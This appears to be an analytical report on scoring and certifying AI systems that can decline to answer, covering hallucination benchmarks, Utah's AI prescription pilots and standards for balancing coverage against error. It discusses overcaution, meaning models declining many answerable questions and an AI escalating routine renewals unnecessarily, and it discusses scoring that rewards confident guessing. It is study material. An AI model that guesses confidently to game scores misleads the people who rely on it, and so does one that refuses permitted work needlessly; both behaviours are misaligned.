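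| The model's reply | How a grader might count it |
|---|---|
| It does not know | Declined |
| Probably yes, but check with a doctor | Wrong, or declined because of the advice to check |
| Both drugs affect the kidneys, with no verdict on combining them | Partly right, or declined |
| It cannot give medical advice | Declined on policy grounds |
| It asks how well the patient's kidneys work | Declined, unless an answer follows |

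The hedged reply in the second row is the hardest to grade. If hedged replies count as declined, a developer can train a model to add "check with a doctor" to every reply, and its mistakes will no longer count toward the error rate, even though the pharmacist still reads that the drugs are probably safe. If they count as ordinary answers, the model gets no credit for a warning that may prevent harm. It seems most sensible to count a reply as an answer if it contains a verdict the reader could act on.

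A policy refusal doesn't indicate how hard the question was, since the model might have answered correctly if its developer had allowed it to. A developer can remedy such a refusal in an afternoon by changing the model's instructions, but a gap in the model's knowledge may require a new model or a human expert.

Large tests produce too many replies for people to read, so another language model often grades them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI warn that such graders may sometimes accept a wrong answer that is a bluff.

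### Why guessing pays

The usual test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by declining. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that work this way, including GPQA (science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam.

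Plain accuracy counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing every time. NIST's face recognition tests also count a refusal as a miss, but they limit the gain from guessing by measuring false alarms.

Developers use these tests to compare models and use similar scoring to train them. If training rewards right answers and doesn't penalize wrong ones, a model learns to answer even when it is unlikely to be right.

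### Stating a confidence target

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in the question's instructions how confident it should be before it answers. If the target is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose chance of being right is *p* can expect an average score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 75%, the deduction is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, one that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6, and at exactly 75% it makes no difference. (The paper prints a deduction of 2 for this target, apparently by mistake. With a deduction of 2, answering would pay above 67%.)

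The choice of target can reverse a ranking. In a hypothetical example, two models each get 100 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 60 right, while Model B answers 60 and gets 54 right.

| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 60 | 54 |
| Target 50%, deduction 1 | 20 | 48 |
| Target 75%, deduction 3 | −60 | 36 |
| Target 90%, deduction 9 | −300 | 0 |

A model that declined every question would score 0 under every rule, so with a 90% target Model B does no better than one that never answers. The table assumes both models behave the same way whatever the target. If Model B could accurately estimate its chance of being correct, it would answer fewer questions when the instructions set a 90% target, and its score would rise above zero.

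Earlier tests had also deducted points for errors, but mostly without telling the model the size of the penalty. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an exam with an unspecified penalty, which students might reasonably call unfair. Stating the target also allows a stricter check, in which a certifier could ask a model the same questions at targets of 50%, 75% and 90%. Coverage should fall as the target rises, and accuracy on answered cases should stay above each target. If the replies were the same at every target, the model would not be following the instruction.

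They also want developers to add targets to the established tests instead of writing new tests for hallucination, the confident invention of facts. A separate hallucination test has little influence if every other test a developer cares about still rewards guessing.

One limitation is that declining always scores zero, even though it can do harm, such as delaying a diagnosis in medicine. If declining lost 0.2 points and an error still lost 3, answering would give a higher expected score above 70% confidence instead of 75%. Whoever sets these numbers is deciding how many delays for patients are worth one error, and statistics alone cannot settle that.

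### Tests that count declined answers separately

SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024, was an early test of factual knowledge that sorted replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) builds on that work and combines the results in a single index:

100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions.

This amounts to a confidence target of 50%, since one wrong answer cancels one right answer. Partly right answers count in the total but neither add nor subtract points, the same as declining. The index runs from −100 to 100. A model that declines every question scores 0, and so does a model that answers every question and gets half right and half wrong. A certifier is unlikely to consider these two models equally safe, so the index needs a coverage figure next to it.

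Results from *KGHaluBench* (2026) show how much plain accuracy can miss. It asks about entities in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, and checks whether each reply fits the entity's description. Two small models did equally well by that measure. The last two rows of the table are recalculated from the published shares.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Reply fits | 38.8% | 38.8% |
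| Reply does not fit | 30.0% | 58.7% |
| Declined | 31.2% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy on answered cases | 56.4% | 39.8% |
| Right minus wrong, per 100 questions | 8.8 | −19.9 |

Gemma answered nearly every question and was wrong almost twice as often, without getting any more right. Other models in the test declined too often, with GPT-oss-20B declining 56% of the questions, GPT-5-Mini 50% and Claude Sonnet 4 49%. Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently. The benchmark's creators recommend "constructive abstention", in which a model that declines also refers the user to reliable information, though nobody checks whether the user follows the referral.

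None of these figures shows whether a model declined the right questions. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on declining, describes a table that separates questions a model should answer from those it should decline. Here is an invented example with 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 answerable questions | 56 | 8 | 16 |
| 20 unanswerable questions | Not possible | 12 | 8 |

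The model declined only 8 of the 20 unanswerable questions and invented answers to the other 12. It also declined 16 answerable questions, which brought its total to 24, close enough to the ideal 20 that its coverage looks almost perfect. Dror and Scurich propose that experts decide in advance which forensic items contain enough information, which would produce the same kind of table for forensic examiners.

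*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, many of which had no definite answer. Some questions left out necessary information or rested on a false premise, and others had answers that nobody knows. Larger models were hardly better at declining than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at declining on average, even in mathematics and science, which this training covers. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the figure may not hold for those now on sale, but the result shows that a model can become more capable and less likely to decline at the same time.

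### How far to trust a model's stated confidence

The way developers train reasoning models probably explains part of that result. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that the usual reward for a right answer doesn't penalize guessing. Training with this reward can make a model's confidence less reliable and increase wrong answers on other kinds of question.

Damani and colleagues trained models to state their confidence with each answer. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the square of the gap between the stated confidence and that score. If a model with a 60% chance of being right states 60%, its average reward is 0.36. If it states 95%, its average reward falls to about 0.24, because the penalty for being wrong at 95% is large. Whatever its chance of being right, a model earns the highest average reward by stating that chance.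 Damani and colleagues report that this training improved both accuracy and the reliability of the stated confidence.

A certifier can check a model's confidence figures against how often its answers are right. If a model assigns 80% confidence to 500 answers, about 400 of them should be right. Figures that pass this check may still be useless for choosing which cases to decline. A model that is right 60% of the time would pass if it assigned 60% to every answer, but no threshold would separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

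The method was not specific to medicine, where the evidence is less encouraging. *Ask Before You Diagnose*, for example, found that most of the models it tested often diagnosed psychiatric cases that lacked enough information. A certifier would therefore want a system's confidence figures tested on patients like those it will serve, including some whose cases it should decline.

Companies' own studies can leave out whether a system declines when it should. Doctronic, a US company with an AI health assistant, compared its system with doctors in 500 urgent-care consultations by phone or video. In its summary, the company reports that the leading diagnosis matched in 81% of cases and the treatment plan in 99.2%, and that experts preferred the AI's performance in 36.1% of the cases where the diagnoses differed. The summary does not give the number of cases in which the AI declined to diagnose,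 or the number in which it should have.

### Utah's agreement on prescription renewals

Doctronic used that study to support an application to Utah, which has let the company's AI handle prescription renewals since January 2026. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend state rules so that companies can test AI under supervision. The Utah Department of Commerce published the terms in *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

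The AI can renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It checks the patient's identity and a photograph of the drug's label, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. A request can end in several ways:

| What happens | Where the request goes | What Doctronic must measure |
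|---|---|---|
| The AI approves it | To the pharmacy | Approval rate, and how often doctors agree |
| The case is complex, outside the guidelines or contains conflicting information | To a doctor | How often doctors agree with the AI's denials |
| The patient or pharmacist asks for a doctor | To a doctor | A separate rate for each, from the second phase |
| The AI cannot identify the patient or the prescription | To a technical support address | Nothing specific |

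Doctronic has to report the number of accepted and denied requests every month, and how often doctors agreed with the AI on each. Escalated cases apparently count as denials, so the state receives both coverage figures and a judgement on whether the AI was right to decline. The FDA's special controls for autism aids, heart rhythm apps and eye-screening software do not clearly require either.

Passing a case to a doctor lowers one measure of the system's performance, its approval rate. But the agreement sets no minimum for that rate, so the AI cannot fail by escalating too often. The rate also covers only "eligible" requests, which the agreement does not define. If Doctronic treated unreadable labels as ineligible, the patients who took those photographs would not be counted and would have only an email address to contact.

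Doctors' oversight loosens in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases every quarter |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a looser second phase, in which the company would check only 10% of cases. The agreement allows the state to amend the plan in writing, but checking so few cases would greatly reduce the chance of finding rare mistakes.

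### What the first results show

The state has published results from the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

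Fierce Healthcare adds that a second doctor reviewed the cases in which the first wanted more information. At least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. This method favors the AI because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first doctor had approved, so a second opinion could only raise the figure.

For every 1,000 requests, these percentages mean about 720 recommended renewals and 280 escalations. The AI's overall score depends on how the escalations count:

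| Treatment of the 280 escalations | First doctor's view of renewals | Either doctor accepted the renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 91% | 97% |
| Counted as errors | 66% | 70% |
| Counted as right if a doctor agreed | 85% | 89% |
| All counted as right | 94% | 98% |

The third row best fits the pilot's purpose because it gives credit for justified caution but not for escalating easy cases. It assumes that the 69% applies to every escalation, although Fierce Healthcare mentions only "clinical" ones.

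The published figures also leave out how often the AI identified the patients who needed a doctor. By the first doctor's judgement, about 258 of the 1,000 requests needed more than a routine renewal. The AI escalated 193 of these and would have renewed the other 65, so it would have missed a quarter of them. If a renewal counts as acceptable when either doctor approved it, the AI would have missed about 22 of 215, or a tenth. The 91% and 97% look more reassuring because most requests are routine.

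These results are weak evidence in either direction. The doctors work with Doctronic, and they judged each case from the information the AI had collected, so they could have missed a side effect it never asked about. The pilot was still in its first phase in August, which suggests the results cover fewer than 250 patients. If they covered 200 requests, the share of appropriate escalations could be from about 57% to 81%.

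The Utah Department of Commerce reported no serious safety incidents in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months into the pilot. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and the doctors as posing minor-to-moderate risk at most. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, describes the system as generally overcautious, "which is good". State officials would like fewer unnecessary escalations in the long term, though, because a patient who waits for a doctor loses the benefit of a quick renewal.

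Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would change the threshold, so the first results would no longer describe the system in use. If Doctronic moved 100 randomly chosen escalations to automatic renewal, about 69 would be cases that doctors had wanted to see. The company would presumably choose better than random, but only another round of full review could show how much better.

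### Two more pilots

Utah has set a stricter test for Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most 4 disagreements in the first group and 9 in the second. Doctronic's agreement rates of 91% and 97% would both fall short, although the companies may define agreement differently.

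Legion's AI must hand a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. These are fixed rules rather than confidence thresholds, so a certifier can test each one with invented patients.

The state's description does not specify whether the agreement rate includes escalated requests. If it covers only renewals, Legion could improve its rate by escalating every doubtful case. If it includes escalations, each overly cautious escalation would count as a disagreement. Doctronic's rate would fall from 91% to 85% if calculated this way. Legion must report accepted and denied renewals every month, so the state could at least see a rise in escalations.

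The third pilot goes beyond renewals to new prescriptions, which Nolla Health began offering for mild to moderate acne in October 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months and forbids the company from disclaiming liability for harm caused by the AI's output. The AI analyses photographs of the face and the patient's answers to set questions. It can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin, which removes most of the difficulty of grading free text.

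ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of review. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. The AI then prescribes on its own for 500 patients, and a doctor checks those prescriptions daily. After that, a doctor checks a weekly sample. Nolla moves to automatic prescribing after fewer patients than Doctronic, even though it starts new treatments. Acne creams are less dangerous than many of the drugs on Doctronic's list, which include blood thinners and heart medicines.

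Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases, but the report on the pilot doesn't give the share of patients the AI passed on to clinicians. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's medical adviser said that patients go to a clinician if they need medicine that is not applied to the skin or if their treatment isn't working. Zach Boyd, the director of Utah's AI office, said Nolla's monthly reports include, for example, the number of patients served and any observed outcomes. Neither of these measures would show how many people the AI had declined to treat.

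### Who checks the checks

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the state had made it, and in April it asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because doctors were still reviewing every request. It invited the board to examine the agreement rates and escalation figures (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The state has since begun an independent evaluation, which could show whether Doctronic's doctors were too lenient. The American College of Physicians wants the board to oppose prescription renewals without a doctor until independent evidence shows they are safe and effective.

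The FDA has taken little part. Its discussion paper on generative AI covers excessive refusals but is not binding. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled it does not plan to intervene in Utah, although federal law does not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. This leaves open whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review.

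## What a standard for high-stakes use would have to specify

An error and a declined case both do harm, and a standard has to weigh one against the other before it can limit either. C. K. Chow, an early researcher in machine reading, worked out how to do this in the 1950s and developed it further in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Under Chow's rule, a system should decline a case when

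probability of error > cost of declining / cost of an error.

If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as declining, the system should decline whenever its chance of being wrong is above 10%. The confidence targets for language models are the same rule expressed as a minimum chance of being right, so a target of 75% means declining when the chance of error is above 25%.

### Which system is better depends on the costs

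Suppose two systems receive the same 1,000 cases. System A answers them all and gets 60 wrong. System B answers 800, gets 16 of those wrong and declines 200. If an error costs 10 units, the totals depend on the cost of a declined case:

| Cost of a declined case | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 160 |
| 1 | 600 | 360 |
| 2.2 | 600 | 600 |
| 3 | 600 | 760 |
| 10 | 600 | 2,160 |

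B is better if the penalty for a declined case is below 2.2, and A is better if it is above 2.2. Leaving declined cases out of a study sets this penalty to zero, as in the first row, while counting them as errors sets it to the full penalty for an error, as in the last row.

The turning point is easiest to understand if B is A with a confidence threshold. In that case, A made 44 errors on the 200 cases that B declines, or 22%, so the average penalty for answering one of those cases is 2.2. If the penalty for declining is 3, B declines too often, though it should still decline any case with more than a 30% chance of error.

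Somebody still has to handle the declined cases. If people decide B's 200 cases and get 15% of them wrong, they make 30 errors, which brings B's total to 46, against 60 for A. With each error weighted at 10, human errors add 1.5 per declined case, and B remains the better choice if staff time and delay add less than another 0.7 per case.

B would produce more errors than A if people got more than 22% of the declined cases wrong. This could happen, because those cases are probably harder than average. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, knowing that the system had declined also raised missed treatments by about a third. A similar increase in people's errors here would raise B's total to 56 and remove most of its advantage.

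### Unequal errors and unknown costs

Missing a disease usually does more harm than a false alarm. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives a general form of Chow's rule that accounts for this difference. Under this rule, the system should decline when the expected loss from its best answer is greater than the loss from declining.

Suppose the penalty is 50 for a missed disease, 5 for a false alarm and 1 for a declined case. Reporting "no disease" is then better than declining only if the chance of disease is below 2%, and reporting "disease" only if it is above 80%. The system should decline everything in between. A single confidence threshold would not work, because a positive result requires more than 80% confidence and a negative one more than 98%.

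It is often hard to weigh errors against declined cases. Franc and colleagues note that the two may have different units, such as missed cancers and weeks of waiting. A certifier can avoid stating weights by limiting either the error rate or the share of declined cases, but Franc and colleagues prove that both approaches lead to the same strategy as explicit weights, which is to answer the least risky cases and decline those beyond a threshold. A certifier who caps the error rate therefore also sets a weight for declined cases, perhaps without realising it.

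A limit on declined cases makes most sense when people can handle only so many of them. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends such a limit when nobody can say exactly how much harm declining does. A clinic with 20 specialist appointments a week, for example, may know its capacity much better than it knows the harm a delay would do.

Chow's rule also needs reliable probabilities. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), earlier research found that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are substantially wrong. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) compares two versions of a medical image model, one that writes its answers as text and one that gives a probability for each permitted answer. They were about equally accurate on most tasks, but the second version's probabilities matched its accuracy much more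 closely. Each task had at most 200 test images, and Tang and Chen do not consider the results evidence that the model is ready for clinics. Even so, two equally accurate systems could decline very different cases, so a certifier has to test what a system declines as well as what it answers.

### Plotting error rate against coverage

A developer can try every threshold and plot the error rate on answered cases against coverage. If B is A with a threshold, the curve passes through 6% error at full coverage and 2% at 80% coverage.

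*OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters* (Geist and Wilkinson, 1992) plots error rate against rejection rate for systems that read handwritten digits. On nearly all the curves, declining the first cases removed many errors and declining later ones removed fewer. Geist also classified 10,000 digits by eye and marked about 122 as ambiguous. If those count as errors, Geist's error rate was 1.57%, almost the same as the best machine's 1.56%. If they are left out, it was 0.35%, less than a quarter of any machine's rate at the same coverage.

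The curve can also show how heavily a developer has weighted declined cases against errors. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains Chow's result that, under the best possible rule, the slope of the curve equals the threshold if errors are counted as a share of all cases. Suppose that with a slightly stricter threshold, the system would decline ten more cases and make one fewer error. The developer has treated an error as about ten times as bad as a declined case, and a certifier can ask doctors whether they agree.

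Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the area under it, which is the average error rate on answered cases across all levels of coverage. Franc and colleagues point out that this is the error rate to expect if someone chose the coverage at random. But a hospital that needs the system to answer 80% of cases has little use for an average that includes the error rate when it answers only 5%.

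Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that the area under the risk-coverage curve gives too much weight to confident mistakes. If a system's most confident answer is wrong and its next nine are right, the error rate starts at 100% and is still 10% after ten answers. In one of their tests, a method scored better on this measure than another that was more accurate and better at recognising its own errors. The better method had made a few confident mistakes on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled.

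Traub and colleagues propose dividing errors by all cases, including declined ones, before calculating the area. In five of six datasets, this changed which three of 13 methods ranked highest. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) shows that the new measure adds nothing when researchers compare two confidence scores for the same model's answers, because it always ranks them in the same order as an older measure. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) notes that definitions of the original area differ, so its values may not be comparable between papers.

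Traub and colleagues recommend their measure for developing and comparing methods. They treat evaluating a particular application at a fixed threshold as a separate task. A certifier needs results at the threshold the product will use, and perhaps at one slightly stricter and one slightly looser.

### Clauses for the test

The maker should set the rule for when the system declines to answer before the test, and give that rule to the certifier. The rule includes the confidence threshold, any quality check, the number of retries and which patients staff should exclude. For a language model, it also includes the model version and its instructions. The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices already recommends setting the analysis plan in advance, but the guidance is nonbinding.

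The test also needs cases that the maker did not use to set the rule. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) estimated from calibration data that a fixed rule would leave 20.8% of cases undecided in a chemical toxicity test. On separate data, the rule left 23.2% undecided.

Every case should appear in the results, with separate counts for unreadable inputs, unfamiliar inputs, low confidence and policy refusals. NIST's face recognition tests come close, since even a crash counts as a miss. But NIST supplies the photographs, so it knows how many there are. In a clinic, a nurse may give up after two blurred pictures and leave no record, so the software would have to log every attempt.

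Makers should report three accuracy figures: one that leaves out declined cases, one that counts them all as right and one that counts them all as wrong. For B, these are 98%, 98.4% and 78.4%. The last two always differ by the share of cases declined, so a reader can work out coverage from them. The FDA already suggests a worst-case calculation, but when a system declines a fifth of its cases, the range between best and worst case is too wide for a reader to conclude much from it. A standard should therefore also require the accuracy of the whole process, including the people who take over declined cases. In the example, this is 95.4% for B and 94% for A.

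A minimum for coverage should apply to the lower end of the margin of error, as the FDA's accuracy minimums for glucose sensors do. B answered 80% of 1,000 cases, so its margin of error runs from about 77% to 82%. With 100 cases, it would run from about 71% to 87%, so B would miss a minimum of 75%. Aviation has the clearest numerical limits on gaps in service, but they apply to satellite signals that many aircraft share. A medical system's coverage depends much more on the patients and staff, as IDx-DR's lower coverage in everyday clinics shows, so the standard would have to specify the setting in which a system must reach the minimum.

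The standard should require both accuracy and coverage for each important group of patients. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* shows why overall figures are not enough. In one language test, answering only half of the cases raised a model's accuracy from 65% to 75% for the group it served worst, but from 77% to 95% for the next-worst group. On a set of celebrity photographs, declining more cases lowered accuracy for the worst-served group.

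FIDO's optional test for phone sensors sets one limit for every group. Laboratories can recruit enough volunteers to check that limit, but patients with a rare condition are harder to find. If a system answers 24 of 30 people in a small group, its coverage is 80%, but the lower end of the margin of error is about 63%. A certifier who required the lower end to meet the 75% minimum would fail the system mainly because the group was small. A standard could instead require a minimum number of people in the largest groups and fail a system on a smaller group only if the upper end of the margin is below 75%.

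### Clauses for use after certification

The standard should name who takes over a declined case and by when. UN Regulation No. 157 does this for automated cars, normally giving the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before the car stops. A hospital has no equivalent to stopping the car, because an untreated patient may keep getting worse. The time limit should therefore cover how long patients wait for an answer. For example, the standard could require that 95% of patients whose cases the system declines get an answer within two weeks. The system's maker cannot guarantee this alone, so the hospital would have to share responsibility.

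A standard would also have to specify the message that accompanies a declined case. Jabbour and colleagues found that when the AI withheld predictions, clinicians rated cases as slightly harder, and missed treatments rose about as much among doctors as among nurse practitioners and physician assistants. *CURE-AI*, a proposed design for clinical AI, would have the system explain why it is uncertain and what information would help. For example, it might pause an insulin recommendation until the patient uploads missing glucose readings. Such an explanation seems more useful than "the model defers to you", but makers would need to test it with clinicians.

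Hospitals and makers should monitor the decline rate, the share of cases the system declines. If B handles 1,000 cases a month and its underlying decline rate is steady, the number it declines will usually fall between about 175 and 225. A number above that range could mean that a camera is faulty, and a number below it could mean that the system is answering cases it should decline. Vara's breast screening software responds by handing a site's scans back to radiologists. The standard could require a similar response, but only where enough staff remain to take the cases.

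*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) proposes attaching legal consequences to such limits. The maker would file a record with an expiry date, a monitoring level and a fallback. Using the system after the expiry date, or failing to withdraw it after an alarm, would breach a legal duty. The paper compares this to an aircraft's airworthiness certificate, which is valid only while the owner maintains the aircraft according to the rules.

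Monitoring may become more important if regulators accept weaker evidence before sale. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the FDA has asked whether strong monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty at approval. With a system that declines cases, hospitals might then reorganise their staff around it before learning what share of cases it answers in practice.

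An update that changes the decline rate should lead to a new review. The maker of IDx-DR tested an update by running the old and new versions on the same stored photographs. This would not work as well for a language model that interviews patients, because the new version may ask questions that the stored answers don't cover. The review should also check which cases changed. An update could decline 50 fewer hard cases and 50 more easy ones, which would make the system worse without changing the overall rate.

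### Would a minimum for coverage make systems guess?

A maker whose system falls just short of the minimum can lower its confidence threshold and pass without improving the system. The harm depends on how far the minimum is from the best threshold. If an error is 10 times as harmful as a declined case, the system should decline when the chance of error is above 10%. Answering 20 cases just beyond that threshold adds about two errors and avoids 20 declined cases, so the total harm barely changes. Making B answer all 200 of its declined cases would add 44 errors, which do more than twice as much harm as the 200 declined cases.

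In *Second opinion needed* (2021), Kompa, Snoek and Beam argue that medical AI must be able to report "I don't know". They found that four of the most widely cited medical machine-learning models published since 2016 had no way to decline to answer. A radiologist quoted in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* also complains that "the software will never say that it doesn't know."

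A minimum coverage requirement will not help when a system answers too many questions. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), reviewers judged that a clinician would decline to answer 38 of 49 altered medical questions. The language model declined only 5 of those 38, along with 2 others that it could have answered. The sample is small, but a model like this would easily meet the requirement.

A minimum answer rate therefore needs to be paired with a limit on errors, and the test should include cases that the system ought to decline. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) shows how to create such cases by removing information from ones that doctors assess with standard scores. Sometimes the missing information cannot change the result, as when three or more points mean high risk, a patient already has four, and the missing blood test could only add points. In other cases, the answer depends on what is missing.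 The models tested were almost always right with complete information but did worse when some was missing. A certifier could require a high answer rate when the missing information cannot change the result and a high decline rate when it can.

A high decline rate does not by itself show that a system is good. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) tested models that grade medical answers, and the two that agreed most with doctors never declined. The paper recommends judging agreement and coverage together, so that models pass likely errors to a doctor and grade the rest.

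### Does counting refusals as failures punish caution?

To stop developers from avoiding difficult cases, NIST counts refusals as failures, but Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI warn that such scoring encourages guessing. Chow's rule supports both concerns. Counting a refusal as a failure penalizes it as much as an error, so the system should decline only if its chance of error is above 100%. That is impossible, so it should always answer. Leaving refusals out of the score removes the penalty for declining, so the system should decline whenever it has any doubt.

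Kompa and colleagues describe a scoring rule between these extremes. Each error adds 1 point, each refusal adds a fixed amount between 0 and 1, and lower scores are better. If a refusal adds 0.1, B scores 36 and A scores 60. This seems a fairer basis for a pass mark than either extreme, as long as the maker also publishes the figure that counts every refusal as a failure. Where nobody can take over in time, a refusal may do as much harm as an error, so NIST's method is appropriate.

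### Can one number serve different uses?

A city hospital may have a specialist on duty, while a rural clinic has to send patients several hours away to see one. If the penalty for a declined case is 1 at the hospital and 3 at the clinic, the hospital should choose system B and the clinic system A, so no single score can rank the two systems correctly for both.

There is still a case for common measures, because makers who choose their own will probably choose flattering ones. *RISED* (2026), a proposed framework for testing AI before use, aims to fill a gap it identifies in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which calls for quantitative evidence but does not prescribe measures or thresholds.

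*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that error costs are usually unknown and describes a method that limits the decline rate separately for positive and negative cases. A medical standard could likewise set separate limits for people with and without the disease. This would prevent a system from meeting the coverage minimum by answering for healthy patients while declining to answer for most ill ones.

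The best compromise is probably to require the same measures everywhere but set the limits for each use, much as ICAO does for different types of flight operation. Certifiers could also publish the point at which the ranking of two systems changes:

(A's errors − B's errors) / (B's declined cases − A's declined cases).

For A and B this is 44/200, or 22%. A hospital then only has to decide whether a declined case is more or less than about a fifth as bad as an error, which is much easier than deciding exactly how bad each one is.
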